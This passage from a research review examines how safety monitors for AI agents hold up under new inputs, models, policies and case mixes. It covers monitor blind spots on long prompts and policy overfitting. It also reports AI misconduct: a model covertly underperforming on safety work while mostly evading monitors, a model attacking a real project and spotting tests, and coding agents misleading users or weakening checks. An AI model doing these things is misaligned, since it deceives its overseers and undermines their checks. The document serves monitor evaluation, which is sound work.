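StepGuard also did well on unfamiliar risks. Zheng and colleagues trained a version on only two of the eight sources of risk in ATBench, and it was 74.9% accurate on the other six, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight and 49.6% for the untrained model. But StepGuard's training generator uses the same method as ATBench to select tools and risks, so this is evidence of transfer to new risks within a familiar style of trace.

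When Zheng and colleagues used StepGuard as a live gate, its effect on harmless tasks depended on the environment. On AgentDojo, the agent still completed 90.7% of its harmless tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time. On AgentHarm, which tests agents with both openly harmful and harmless requests, the gate reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks from 70.9% to 52.8%.

### Longer inputs

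Agent traces can become very long, especially when an agent reads whole files. Kramár and colleagues tested how prompt length affects probes. They used single prompts rather than agent traces, but the mechanism would be the same. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, chose thresholds on other short prompts, and tested the probes on software code with requests for help with cyberattacks buried in it. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

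| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, scored by its highest tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, scored by its highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
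| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores over all tokens. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores +5 and every other token scores −1. A prompt with 100 harmful tokens and 50 others averages +3. With 899,900 others, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but a million tokens with small weights can still outweigh the important ones.

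Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, which have more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.1% for a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000 tokens.

Kramár and colleagues found two repairs that worked. One, a windowed probe, scores each prompt by its highest weighted average over any 10 consecutive tokens, so a single odd token has less influence. The other trains the probe on long prompts as well. It did slightly better but made training 22 times as expensive. Neither repair fixed the probe's failures under other kinds of change. The windowed probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten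 as stories.

Chen and colleagues found that average accuracy on TraceSafe was stable for traces of up to about 22,000 characters and rose for the longest ones. They suggest that short traces consist mostly of tool schemas, while long ones contain more of the agent's behaviour.

The two results are compatible. The traces in TraceSafe are far shorter than the Gemini prompts. TraceSafe also cuts off each unsafe trace at the flawed step, so the flaw is always near the end, while Kramár and colleagues put the harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code. A company should therefore test its monitor at the lengths its agent actually produces, with the unsafe action at different points in the trace.

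A transfer test should also check whether the monitor reads the whole trace. In their benchmark tests, Jiao and Anderson gave every monitor at most 16,384 tokens and cut the middle out of longer traces. This keeps the user's request and the agent's latest action, but it could remove an unauthorised payment made halfway through.

### A new agent

An operator can replace the model behind an agent while keeping the same tools, users and rules. The new model's explanations, order of tool calls and mistakes may differ from the old model's.

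A probe on the agent's own activations stops working when the operator replaces the agent's model, because the probe's weights only fit the activations of the model it was trained on. The operator has to train a new probe on labelled traces run through the new model. Monitors that read the text of a trace, and probes that use a separate model, such as TACIT, can keep running after the switch, but their accuracy may change.

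An adapter can remove some of the differences between agents by converting plans from different planning systems into one format. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, built one for Safiron, a guard that checks an agent's plan before the agent acts. They report robust transfer across settings.

Safiron did much worse in Zheng and colleagues' tests on other benchmarks. Its accuracy on R-Judge was 53.5%, about what a monitor would get by flagging every trace, and its average F1 on single actions was 45.4. Safiron was designed for plans, whereas these tests used finished traces and single actions. They changed the type of input as well as its source, so the low scores don't show that the adapter failed. But an adapter can only standardise how a plan is written, and a new agent may also make mistakes that were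 absent from the guard's training data.

Benchmark designers have started to adapt the content of their tests as well as the format. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) uses ATBench's generator to produce traces for these two agents. For OpenClaw, it replaces the general list of tools with the sensitive actions the agent can take and adapts the list of risks to match. Some dangers enter early, through a tool description or the saved state of a session, and cause harm only when the agent takes a later action.

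A new model can also behave in ways its predecessor didn't. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no such underperformance, so testing the monitors on its traces could not have revealed this weakness.

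Newer models may also make test traces less realistic. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) examines a test in which a Claude model attacked a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less and more often said that they were being tested. If an agent behaves better because it recognises a test, the test traces will contain fewer unsafe actions than real use would, and perhaps different ones. A monitor trained on those traces could also learn to rely on remarks about being tested instead of the agent's actions. Researchers can delete the remarks, but that won't show what the agent would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

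The cleanest way to measure the effect of a new agent is to run the old and new agents on the same tasks, with the same tools and rules, and label both sets of traces by the same criteria. None of these studies does this. The closest is TACIT's held-out result on OpenAgentSafety, which includes traces from five agents, but the tools, tasks and labels are new too. A company about to switch models can run the comparison itself. Harmless tasks alone are enough to estimate the change in the false positive rate. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because the new agent may fail in ways the company's test tasks don't provoke.

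## Transfer to users and operators with different rules

New rules change which verdict is correct even if the trace stays the same, whereas new tools and log formats change what a monitor reads. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* that an agent that buys alcohol may be doing its job on a shopping website but breaking the rules of a workplace procurement system. The correct verdict can also depend on what a particular user has agreed to and on a person's role, since a doctor may open records that a billing clerk may not.

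In medical terms, the two settings have different outcomes. Debray and colleagues give the example of a model developed to predict fatal events and then tested on non-fatal ones. A poor result on the non-fatal events wouldn't mean the model had become worse at predicting fatal ones.

Adjusting the scores doesn't generally solve this problem. Suppose a monitor scores alcohol purchases at 0.7 and sharing a customer's address with a courier at 0.4. Firm A forbids the purchases and allows the sharing, so a threshold of 0.5 works. Firm B allows the purchases and forbids the sharing. Any threshold low enough to catch the sharing also flags the purchases, and rescaling the scores leaves them in the same order. The monitor needs Firm B's rules as an input, or examples labelled according to those rules. A new threshold can help if the firms differ only in how strict they are about the same things.

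### How four benchmarks define "unsafe"

Benchmarks also have different rules. Suppose an agent responds to the ambiguous request "Sort out this invoice" by paying it, with no attacker involved. The four benchmarks would probably treat this trace differently:

| Benchmark | How a trace gets its label | Likely label for the payment |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | A program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's planted instruction | Safe, because there was no attack |
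| R-Judge | People read the trace and judge it | Depends on how they read the request |
| ATBench | The trace is unsafe if any step is unsafe | Unsafe if the labellers consider the payment unauthorised |
| ASSEBench | Experts judge the trace and relabel ambiguous ones by a strict and a lenient standard | Unsafe if strict, safe if lenient |

A program and a person can also label the same attack differently. If a planted instruction asks for a transfer of €1,000 and the agent sends the attacker €100, a program that checks for the exact amount will record the attack as a failure, but a person might count it as a success. ASSEBench includes runs of AgentDojo tasks that experts labelled by hand, so similar runs can have different labels in the two benchmarks.

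The more accurate monitor for a firm with strict rules can be the less accurate one for a firm with lenient rules. In *AgentAuditor*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models as prompted judges on 1,476 traces, each labelled under both ASSEBench's strict standard and its lenient one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 83.5% accurate by the strict labels and 74.1% by the lenient ones, while GPT-4.1 rose from 78.2% to 90.0%.

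The published scores also reveal how many labels changed. For any monitor,

share flagged + share unsafe = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1)

For GPT-4.1, this sum is 1.030 with the strict labels and 0.766 with the lenient ones. If the model flagged the same traces both times, the difference must come from the labels, so about 26% of the traces, or 390, changed from unsafe to safe. The scores for Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 give almost the same figure.

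Claude flagged about 68% of these disputed traces and GPT-4.1 flagged about 28%. On the other traces, where the two standards give the same label, GPT-4.1 was more accurate, at about 96% compared with about 89% for Claude. GPT-4.1 scored lower by the strict standard only because it did not flag most of the disputed traces.

Labelled examples can teach a judge the local standard. Luo and colleagues set aside about a tenth of the traces, had the judge write out the reasoning behind each one's label, and then showed it the three most similar examples with each new trace. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 86.5% by the strict labels and 93.8% by the lenient ones, which narrowed the gap between the two from 11.8 points to 7.3. Some of the improvement may come from showing the judge traces from the same source, whatever their labels. Still, a firm could try this with 150 traces labelled by its own rules,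 without training a model.

### What individual users approve

Users disagree about what an agent may do, even within one firm. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. For each request, such as booking a trip, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular pieces of their data and whether it should ask again next time.

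Participants chose "always share" for 56% of the data in entertainment tasks and 22% in financial ones. They withheld passport details 54% of the time, so a monitor with one fixed rule for passport details would go against users' choices in at least 46% of cases. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the study's data, notes that participants were unanimous on few items.

Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict these choices. Without a history of the user's decisions, it was 66.9% accurate. The full version, which used that history and the choices of similar users, was 85.1% accurate. The full model's precision and recall suggest that about 70% of the decisions were approvals, so a rule that always approved would have done about as well as the model without history.

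A user's approval is also an imperfect label for safety. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. A monitor trained on their approvals would learn to allow this unnecessary sharing. The tasks were imaginary, so people might be more or less careful with their real data.

Developers who use coding agents also want different amounts of control. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 of them. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The researchers then built Hedwig, a coding agent that uses a developer's past approvals and refusals to learn when to ask for permission.

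The test of Hedwig used two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. Hedwig learned from 20 made-up decisions by each developer, then completed the same two programming tasks for both, which involved 11 changes to the code. A language model judged that four of those changes needed a check-in for the cautious developer and none did for the permissive one. A fixed gate that stopped at those four changes would be right every time for the cautious developer but raise four false alarms for the permissive one.

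Hedwig asked the cautious developer six times, including all four times it should have, and asked the permissive developer four times, all unnecessarily. For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Code written descriptions of the same preferences. Claude Code never interrupted the permissive developer, but it asked the cautious one only twice. It missed two changes to function signatures, which the written preferences explicitly required it to ask about. The experiment used two invented developers and one run per condition, so it can't show which approach is better, but it does show that an agent may not follow a preference even when it is written down.

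### Guards that read a written policy

The obvious solution is to give the guard the operator's rules along with the trace. This works well when the rules are simple and explicit. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that GuardAgent was more than 98% accurate on a test of access control in healthcare.

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2026) trained guard models to judge text by whatever policy a user supplies. Their guards were more accurate than guards with fixed categories of harm, even on the traditional categories. But a guard that receives a policy may not rely on it, a problem called policy overfitting. If every policy in its training data forbids sharing passwords, it can learn to flag shared passwords regardless of the policy, and will then wrongly flag them at a firm whose agent is supposed to distribute temporary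 passwords.

The clearest demonstration comes from images rather than agent traces. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained a guard on each of five policies, ranging from very permissive to very restrictive, and tested each guard on all five. With ordinary fine-tuning, the guard trained on the most permissive policy learned to call every image safe and scored 0% on the other four. The guard trained on the most restrictive policy did badly on the two most permissive ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of having it copy examples, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

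Adding policies to the training data doesn't necessarily teach a guard to apply new ones. Pham and colleagues expanded their small guard's training data with training policies from PolicyGuardBench, Wen and colleagues' benchmark of agent traces and rules. The guard's score on the benchmark's test set rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but it improved only slightly on ATBench and on DynaBench, Hoover and colleagues' collection of user-defined policies. The gain was mostly limited to policies similar to those it had trained on.

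This may not matter to a company with only one set of rules. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), from AWS AI Labs, trains guards for particular deployments by running tool calls in a test environment and recording whether they break the deployment's policy. An attacker model keeps generating new requests, and the guard trains on the results. Compared with only putting the policy in the agent's prompt, the final guard reduced successful attacks by 40–44% and rejected fewer harmless requests. The 254 test scenarios were new, but they appear to come from the same ten policy families as the training scenarios. The result supports training a guard for known rules, but it provides little evidence of how the guard would handle a new customer's rules.

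A buyer can test for policy overfitting by running the guard on each trace twice, with opposite rules. For a trace in which the agent pays a €300 bill without asking, one rule could be "Payments under €500 need no approval" and the other "Every payment needs approval", so the correct verdict changes from safe to unsafe. A guard that gives the same verdict both times is ignoring the rule, however accurate it is on a benchmark. The buyer should include rules that permit things most firms forbid, because a guard is most likely to follow its training instead of the rule in those cases.

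### PolicyGuardBench and its unseen websites

PolicyGuardBench provides the most direct test of rules on agent traces. It contains 59,997 pairs, each consisting of a trace and a rule that the agent may or may not have broken. Wen and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They took 733 traces of one agent using WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and rewrote them as short lists of actions such as "Click link 'My Account'".
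2. GPT-4o proposed two or three rules for each trace. After the researchers filtered these, 2,195 remained.
3. They matched rules to traces from the same website, including traces from other sections of the site.
4. People labelled a sample of the pairs, and a language model, gpt-oss-120B, imitated their decisions on the rest. People reviewed the cases where it was unsure or inconsistent.

Guards built to detect harmful content did not work for this task. Llama Guard 3 flagged nearly every pair, and Llama Guard 2 flagged almost none. Wen and colleagues' guard, PolicyGuard-4B, was 90.1% accurate, compared with 69.0% for a similar small model without the training. But it missed nearly one violation in five, and these misses made up about 90% of its errors. Many of the misses involved rules that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a ban on scrolling, or a final confirmation that the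 agent had skipped.

To test transfer, they left each website out of training in turn:

| Website left out | Accuracy on the other four | Accuracy on the website left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 93.1% | 91.2% | 2.0 |
| Map | 93.6% | 90.2% | 3.4 |
| Reddit | 93.3% | 90.2% | 3.0 |
| Shopping | 93.6% | 91.7% | 1.9 |
| Shopping administration | 92.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |
| **Mean** | **93.3%** | **90.8%** | **2.5** |

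The average loss of 2.5 points is much smaller than the 20.5 points that TACIT lost when Jiao and Anderson held out whole benchmarks. But much less changed between these websites than between those benchmarks. The same agent produced all the traces, the same program formatted them, and the same models wrote the rules and most of the labels. Two of the five websites are for online shopping, one for customers and the other for staff.

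The rules also have a lot in common. For example, "Do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step" makes sense on almost any website. A real company might instead require a manager's signature for purchases from a new supplier, and the guard would need to know who the managers are and which suppliers are new. The test is good evidence that a guard can apply familiar kinds of rule on an unfamiliar website, but it doesn't measure transfer to a different organisation's policies.

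The size of the gap is also uncertain. The guards in this test scored higher on their four familiar websites than PolicyGuard-4B did on the main test, even though they had less training data. The main test never split pairs from the same trace between the training and test data. If the website test did, the 93.3% score on the familiar websites would be too high and the true gap even smaller.

Wen and colleagues also tried using PolicyGuard-4B to block actions while the agent was running. It stopped 72% of the actions that would have broken a rule, and the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. Those percentages match an increase from 5 to 8 tasks out of 49, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

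### Languages and groups of users

No one has published a test of monitors on agent traces in different languages. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that ASSEBench, like existing benchmarks, is entirely in English. Akhi's test of prompt injection included a few attacks in other languages, but those were single prompts, not agent traces. A company whose customers write in Spanish or Hindi therefore has no published figures on how well monitors work in those languages.

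Language could matter even if the agent's tool calls look the same everywhere, because users give permission in their own language. A monitor that misreads a polite, indirect request in Japanese could flag a payment the user authorised, or pass one the user didn't. A company can start testing for this by translating the user messages in its labelled traces, leaving the tool calls unchanged, and counting how many verdicts change. Translated English doesn't capture how people phrase requests in another language, so the company also needs some traces from real speakers.

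Results by user group are missing too, although Wu and colleagues' study gives reasons to expect differences. Older participants were less likely to choose "always share", and people who knew more about AI and used it more were more willing to share. Men and women differed little. A monitor that followed the average preference would allow more sharing than many older users want.

An overall figure can hide such a difference. Suppose a monitor has a false positive rate of 5% for most users and 30% for a group that accounts for 5% of safe traces. The overall rate is 6.25%, and the company won't see the group's higher rate unless it breaks the figure down by group.

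### When the labels are wrong

Sometimes a monitor disagrees with a label because the labeller made a mistake. A few such mistakes have little effect on results from a balanced benchmark, but they can invalidate a test on realistic traffic, where unsafe traces are rare.

If a test set has 10,000 traces, 100 of them unsafe, and 1% of the labels in each class are wrong, then one unsafe trace is labeled safe and 99 safe traces are labeled unsafe. The test set therefore appears to contain 99 + 99 = 198 unsafe traces. A perfect monitor flags only the 100 that are unsafe, and 99 of these are labeled correctly, so its measured sensitivity is 99 / 198, or 50%. If half of the traces were unsafe, the same rate of label error would give a measured sensitivity of 99%.

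Real labels are often less accurate than this. Luo and colleagues found that individual human annotators averaged 95.7% accuracy on R-Judge and 94.3% on ASSEBench's security traces. If 5% of labels were wrong, the perfect monitor in the example would appear to catch only 16% of unsafe traces.

Label errors also limit what PolicyGuardBench can show. When people relabelled 287 of its pairs, they agreed with 89.8% of the original labels. A guard that always agreed with those people would therefore score about 90%. PolicyGuard-4B (90.1%), Llama 3.3 70B (90.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (89.8%) all score roughly the same as that, so the benchmark doesn't show which of the three is best. The errors may also have raised PolicyGuard-4B's score, because it was trained on labels from the same process and could have learned to repeat that process's mistakes.

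The standard remedy is double labelling. Two people label every trace without seeing each other's answers, and a third, the adjudicator, decides where they differ. Suppose each person is wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes are independent. In the example, the first two will disagree on about 198 traces and make the same mistake on one. The adjudicator will get about two of the 198 wrong. That leaves about three wrong labels instead of 100, and the perfect monitor's measured sensitivity rises from 50% to 97%.

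Labellers' mistakes usually aren't independent, because a trace that confuses one labeller tends to confuse the other. If half of each labeller's mistakes are shared, about 50 wrong labels never reach the adjudicator, and measured sensitivity rises only to about 66%. Labellers with different backgrounds, such as a security engineer and someone who does the agent's job, are less likely to make the same mistakes.

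Rechecking only the traces where the monitor and the label disagree is cheaper than labelling everything twice. In the first example, that would be just 100 traces. But this can only raise the monitor's measured accuracy, because it never finds cases where the monitor and the label are both wrong. The company should also recheck a random sample of the traces where they agree, and reviewers shouldn't see the monitor's verdict in either group.

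Adjudication can correct a misreading of the trace, but it can't settle a question that the rules leave open. Wen and colleagues found that most remaining disagreements came from ambiguous rules or from traces that required specialist knowledge. A disputed payment should go to an adjudicator who has the authority to decide what the company's payment rule means. The adjudicator should then write the answer into the rule so that later labellers and the monitor can use it. If nobody can settle the question yet, the trace should keep a separate "ambiguous" label, and the company should report the monitor's accuracy twice, once counting those traces as safe and once counting them as unsafe.

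## When unsafe cases are rarer or harder to spot

A new setting can have the same tools, agent and rules as the test collection but a different mix of cases. Unsafe traces may be rarer than in the collection, so a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false. They may also be harder to spot, so the monitor misses more of them.

### Rare unsafe traces and false alarms

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of unsafe traces and flags 1% of safe ones, and both rates are the same in every setting. On 10,000 traces, it gives these results:

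| Unsafe traces | Unsafe traces flagged | Safe traces flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 100 | 7% |

The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

odds that an alarm is right = (sensitivity / false positive rate) × odds that a trace is unsafe

For this monitor, the ratio in brackets is 80. If one trace in 100 is unsafe, the odds that a trace is unsafe are 1 to 99 before the monitor flags it. Multiplying those odds by 80 gives about 0.8 to 1, so a flagged trace has about a 45% chance of being unsafe.

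If one trace in 1,000 is unsafe, the ratio would have to be about 9,000 for 90% of alarms to be right. At the same sensitivity, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 11,000 safe traces. To show this with 95% confidence, a company would need to test the monitor on about 34,000 safe traces without a false alarm. The largest of the six benchmarks that Jiao and Anderson used has 2,293 traces in total.

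Unsafe traces make up 41% to 53% of five of those benchmarks, 18% of AgentDojo, and 75% of the main part of *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents' own mistakes. Precision measured on such collections doesn't carry over to a setting with fewer unsafe cases. On *OSGuard*, for example, a guard called DeAction caught only 21% of unsafe actions, with a precision of 82%. Its precision would be lower where unsafe actions are rarer, even if it caught the same share of them.

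The share of unsafe cases also depends on whether the unit is a trace or a step. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a safe trace as a false positive if the guard intervenes at any step. A buyer should combine a false-positive rate counted this way with the share of unsafe traces, not the share of unsafe steps. In HINTBench, about 72% of all traces are unsafe, but only about 7% of all steps are. If one run in 100 is unsafe and each unsafe run has one bad step out of 24, then one step in 2,400 is unsafe. For a gate with the example monitor's rates per step, 3% of alarms would then be correct.

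A company can't work out these error rates from the flag rate on its dashboard. When unsafe traces drop from one in ten to one in 1,000, the example monitor's flag rate falls from 8.9% to 1.1%, but it could fall by the same amount if the monitor had started to miss attacks. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail built for production use, also distinguishes block rates from error rates. Block rates can point to traces worth investigating, but estimating error rates requires labelled examples.

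### How often real agents misbehave

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the AI research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. A language model judged whether the agent had misled the user about its work or weakened a check on it, and found severe cases of misleading the user in 1.8% of sessions. If the example monitor's error rates applied to these sessions, about 59% of its alarms for such cases would be correct.

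That 1.8% itself comes from a monitor. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of sessions as severe, those errors would account for more than half of the cases. The researchers tried to prevent this by having another model argue against each severe verdict. Frequency also varied greatly between users. Severe cases of weakening a check appeared in 1.9% of sessions from the public dataset, and one user accounted for almost half of them, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit review rules for the agent to break.

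A broader definition gives a much higher figure. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real sessions and counts many kinds of misalignment between developers and agents. Within the same repository, misalignment occurred in 52% of sessions that followed a session with misalignment, compared with 34% of those that followed a session without it. If the overall rate is steady from one session to the next, these figures imply that about 41% of sessions had some misalignment. The rate per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, so frequency estimates can go out of date.

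### When unsafe traces are harder to spot

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of blatant unsafe traces and 40% of subtle ones. If 90% of the unsafe traces are blatant, its sensitivity is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

If only 20% are blatant, its sensitivity is

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%

The monitor is the same, but it now misses about half of the unsafe traces instead of a tenth.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports a similar difference for a real guard. Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of the unsafe cases in a hand-picked set but only 54% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo. Its false positive rate was almost the same on both, at 9% and 10%, so a company that tracked only false alarms would have missed the difference in detection.

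### Why ranking and calibration respond differently

A change in case mix can worsen a model's calibration without affecting how well it ranks cases, or the reverse. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2025) argues that which of the two worsens depends on whether the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features.

A prognosis usually runs from cause to effect. Age and cholesterol, for example, contribute to a later heart attack. The diagram for this case is

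setting → features → outcome

The arrow from the setting to the features means that a specialist clinic may see older and sicker patients than a general practice. No arrow runs directly from the setting to the outcome, so patients with the same features have the same risk in both places. A model that gives correct risks in one place therefore stays calibrated in the other. Its AUC changes, because AUC also depends on how varied the patients are.

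A diagnosis usually runs from effect back to cause. A heart attack causes chest pain and an abnormal heart trace, and the doctor works backwards from these signs. The diagram is

setting → outcome → features

Here the setting changes only the share of patients who have the disease. The range of signs among sick patients is the same everywhere, as is the range among healthy patients. Sensitivity, the false positive rate and AUC depend only on the scores within each group, so they stay the same, but calibration changes. In van Amsterdam's simulation, a test result halfway between the average for sick patients and the average for healthy ones means a 20% chance of disease in a screening programme where 20% of people are sick, and a 50% chance in a hospital where half are.

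The guarantee for prognosis requires that the model is correctly calibrated for every kind of patient and that the new setting has no kinds of patient that were absent from the old one. If a model overestimates the risk for diabetics, its average calibration will get worse in a diabetes clinic.

To test the theory, van Amsterdam used 1,170 published validations of heart disease models. The variance of the relative change in AUC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the validations involved diagnostic models, and the data didn't include a measure of calibration.

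Individual models can behave quite differently. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* tested a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. The model overestimated risk at the new site, where a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of about 26%, even though calibration should have held because this is a prognosis. AUC barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.72, but the margin of error was wide because the new site had only 100 patients. The sites may have differed in a cause of inflammation that the model left out.

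The theory also implies that if ranking and calibration are both stable, the two settings probably had a similar mix of cases, so even this good result shows little about transfer. If only one is stable, that is stronger evidence that the model can cope with a real change.

### A harm predictor and an injection detector

Consider a gate that estimates the chance that an agent's next action will destroy data. The action causes the harm, so this harm predictor fits the diagram for prognosis. Suppose its estimates are correct and two firms' agents take these actions:

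| Action | Chance of harm | Share of actions at Firm A | Share of actions at Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 1% | 80% | 10% |
| Edit a file | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Delete a file | 50% | 10% | 10% |

The gate's AUC is 0.90 at Firm A and 0.69 at Firm B. Every estimate is still correct, but most actions at Firm B are edits with the same score, so the score doesn't distinguish the edits that will go wrong from the others.

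An injection detector, which looks for malicious instructions in the web pages an agent reads, fits the diagram for diagnosis because an instruction the attacker has already planted causes the suspicious wording. If attacks become rarer but otherwise stay the same, the detector keeps its sensitivity and false positive rate, but its scores are no longer accurate as probabilities. Suppose they were calibrated on a collection in which half the pages were malicious. In a setting where one page in 100 is malicious, a score of 50% corresponds to a real chance of 1%, and a score of 90% to about 8%. Correcting the scores for the new base rate can fix this.

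Both guarantees break easily. If attackers also use subtler wording, the setting affects the features directly, and the detector's sensitivity can fall. The diagram for diagnosis therefore covers attacks that become rarer but not attacks that become harder to spot. Reviews of medical diagnostic tests similarly find that sensitivity and specificity vary with how common the disease is. The harm predictor's guarantee fails if one firm keeps backups that the gate has no information about, because deleting a file is then less harmful there.

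A monitor that judges whole traces usually both infers earlier attacks from the evidence they leave and predicts harm from its causes. If an agent obeys a planted instruction to make a payment, the wording on the page is evidence of the attack and the payment is a cause of the harm.

The features and the outcome can also share a hidden cause. Smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, so yellow fingers help to predict cancer without causing it. Similarly, an attacker's skill could affect both the wording of an instruction and the chance that the agent obeys it. If the hidden cause changes with the setting, neither calibration nor ranking is guaranteed to hold, so a company with such a monitor has to measure both.

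### Telling a harder case mix from a worse monitor

If AUC falls in a new setting, the cases may be harder to rank or the monitor's scores may have become less accurate. Model-based concordance separates the two. It is the AUC that a model would have on the new cases if all its predicted probabilities were correct. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, describe how to calculate it:

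1. Run the model on the new cases and record each predicted probability.
2. Give each case an invented outcome by chance, using its own predicted probability.
3. Calculate the AUC for the invented outcomes.
4. Repeat at least 100 times and take the average.

This calculation needs no real labels. The 0.69 for Firm B, for example, comes only from the predicted risks and the mix of actions. If the firm then labels its actions and measures an AUC of 0.69, the case mix explains the whole drop from 0.90. If it measures 0.60, the gate's scores have also become less accurate.

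The method can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in AUC. In one of Nieboer and colleagues' simulations, the new patients were more varied, but the model's predictor was less strongly related to the outcome. AUC stayed at 0.92, while the model-based concordance was 0.96. In another simulation, the patients were more alike and the model was still correct. AUC fell to 0.88, about the same as the model-based concordance.

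In these simulations, Wang and Lee's shuffling test raised an alarm in at most 3% of samples when the model had become worse, but in up to 39% when the model was still correct.

The same patterns appear in real data. Nieboer and colleagues used data from one trial to build a model that predicts death after brain injury, and its AUC there was 0.71. In another study the AUC was 0.72 but the model-based concordance was 0.77, so the model probably transferred less well than the similar AUCs suggest. In a third study the AUC fell to 0.68, but most of this drop probably came from the case mix, because the model-based concordance was only 0.69.

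Model-based concordance works for an agent monitor only if the monitor's scores can be trusted as probabilities. A guard that scores half its traces 0.01 and the other half 0.99 has a model-based concordance of 0.99, even if it assigns those scores at random. An injection detector's scores need correcting for the new base rate before the method is used.

In *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) use local labels to adjust the predictions before calculating the concordance. They also pool information across hospitals, which helps when each has few patients. In a simulation of 40 hospitals with 200 patients each, the typical error was 0.028, compared with 0.047 for the ordinary AUC. A vendor with many small customers could use the same approach, but it pulls unusual hospitals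 towards the average and so understates how much settings differ.

For the many guards that output only "safe" or "unsafe", a simpler check is to report results separately for each kind of case. If the monitor in the earlier example still catches 95% of blatant traces and 40% of subtle ones, only the mix of cases has changed. If it now catches 80% of the blatant traces, it is doing worse on them.

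*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of actions by agents that operate a computer: actions in which the agent obeys an attacker, harmful actions that come from the agent's own mistakes, and irrelevant actions that do no direct harm.

Each category has to mean the same thing in both settings and contain cases that are about equally hard in both. It also needs enough cases. If a monitor catches three of six unsafe traces, its true sensitivity could be from about 12% to 88%. With about 100 traces in a category, the margin of error is at most 10 points either way.

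**Reweighting.** A company with few labels of its own can give more weight to the labelled traces that resemble its traffic. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, set out the method, which for a monitor would work like this:

1. Pool the labelled traces from a benchmark with unlabelled traces from the company.
2. Fit a model that estimates the probability p that a trace came from the company, given features such as its length and tools. This is a membership model, like the one that Debray and colleagues use, but without the safe or unsafe label.
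3. Give each benchmark trace the weight p / (1 − p). A trace with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with p = 0.2 gets 0.25.
4. Calculate the monitor's weighted average error on the benchmark traces.

Only features that correlate with the monitor's errors matter. For example, if the monitor is equally accurate on short and long traces, a difference in trace length needs no correction.

Reweighting requires that traces with the same features have the same chance of being unsafe in both settings. This holds for the harm predictor but not for the injection detector, because a suspicious phrase is more likely to be a real attack where attacks are common. If the only change is that attacks are rarer, the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate carry over, so it doesn't need reweighting.

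The benchmark must also contain every kind of trace that the company has. If the company's agent uses a payment tool and the benchmark has no traces with one, there are no relevant traces to give more weight to. Matching on more features makes it more plausible that matching traces carry the same risk, but it leaves fewer traces that match.

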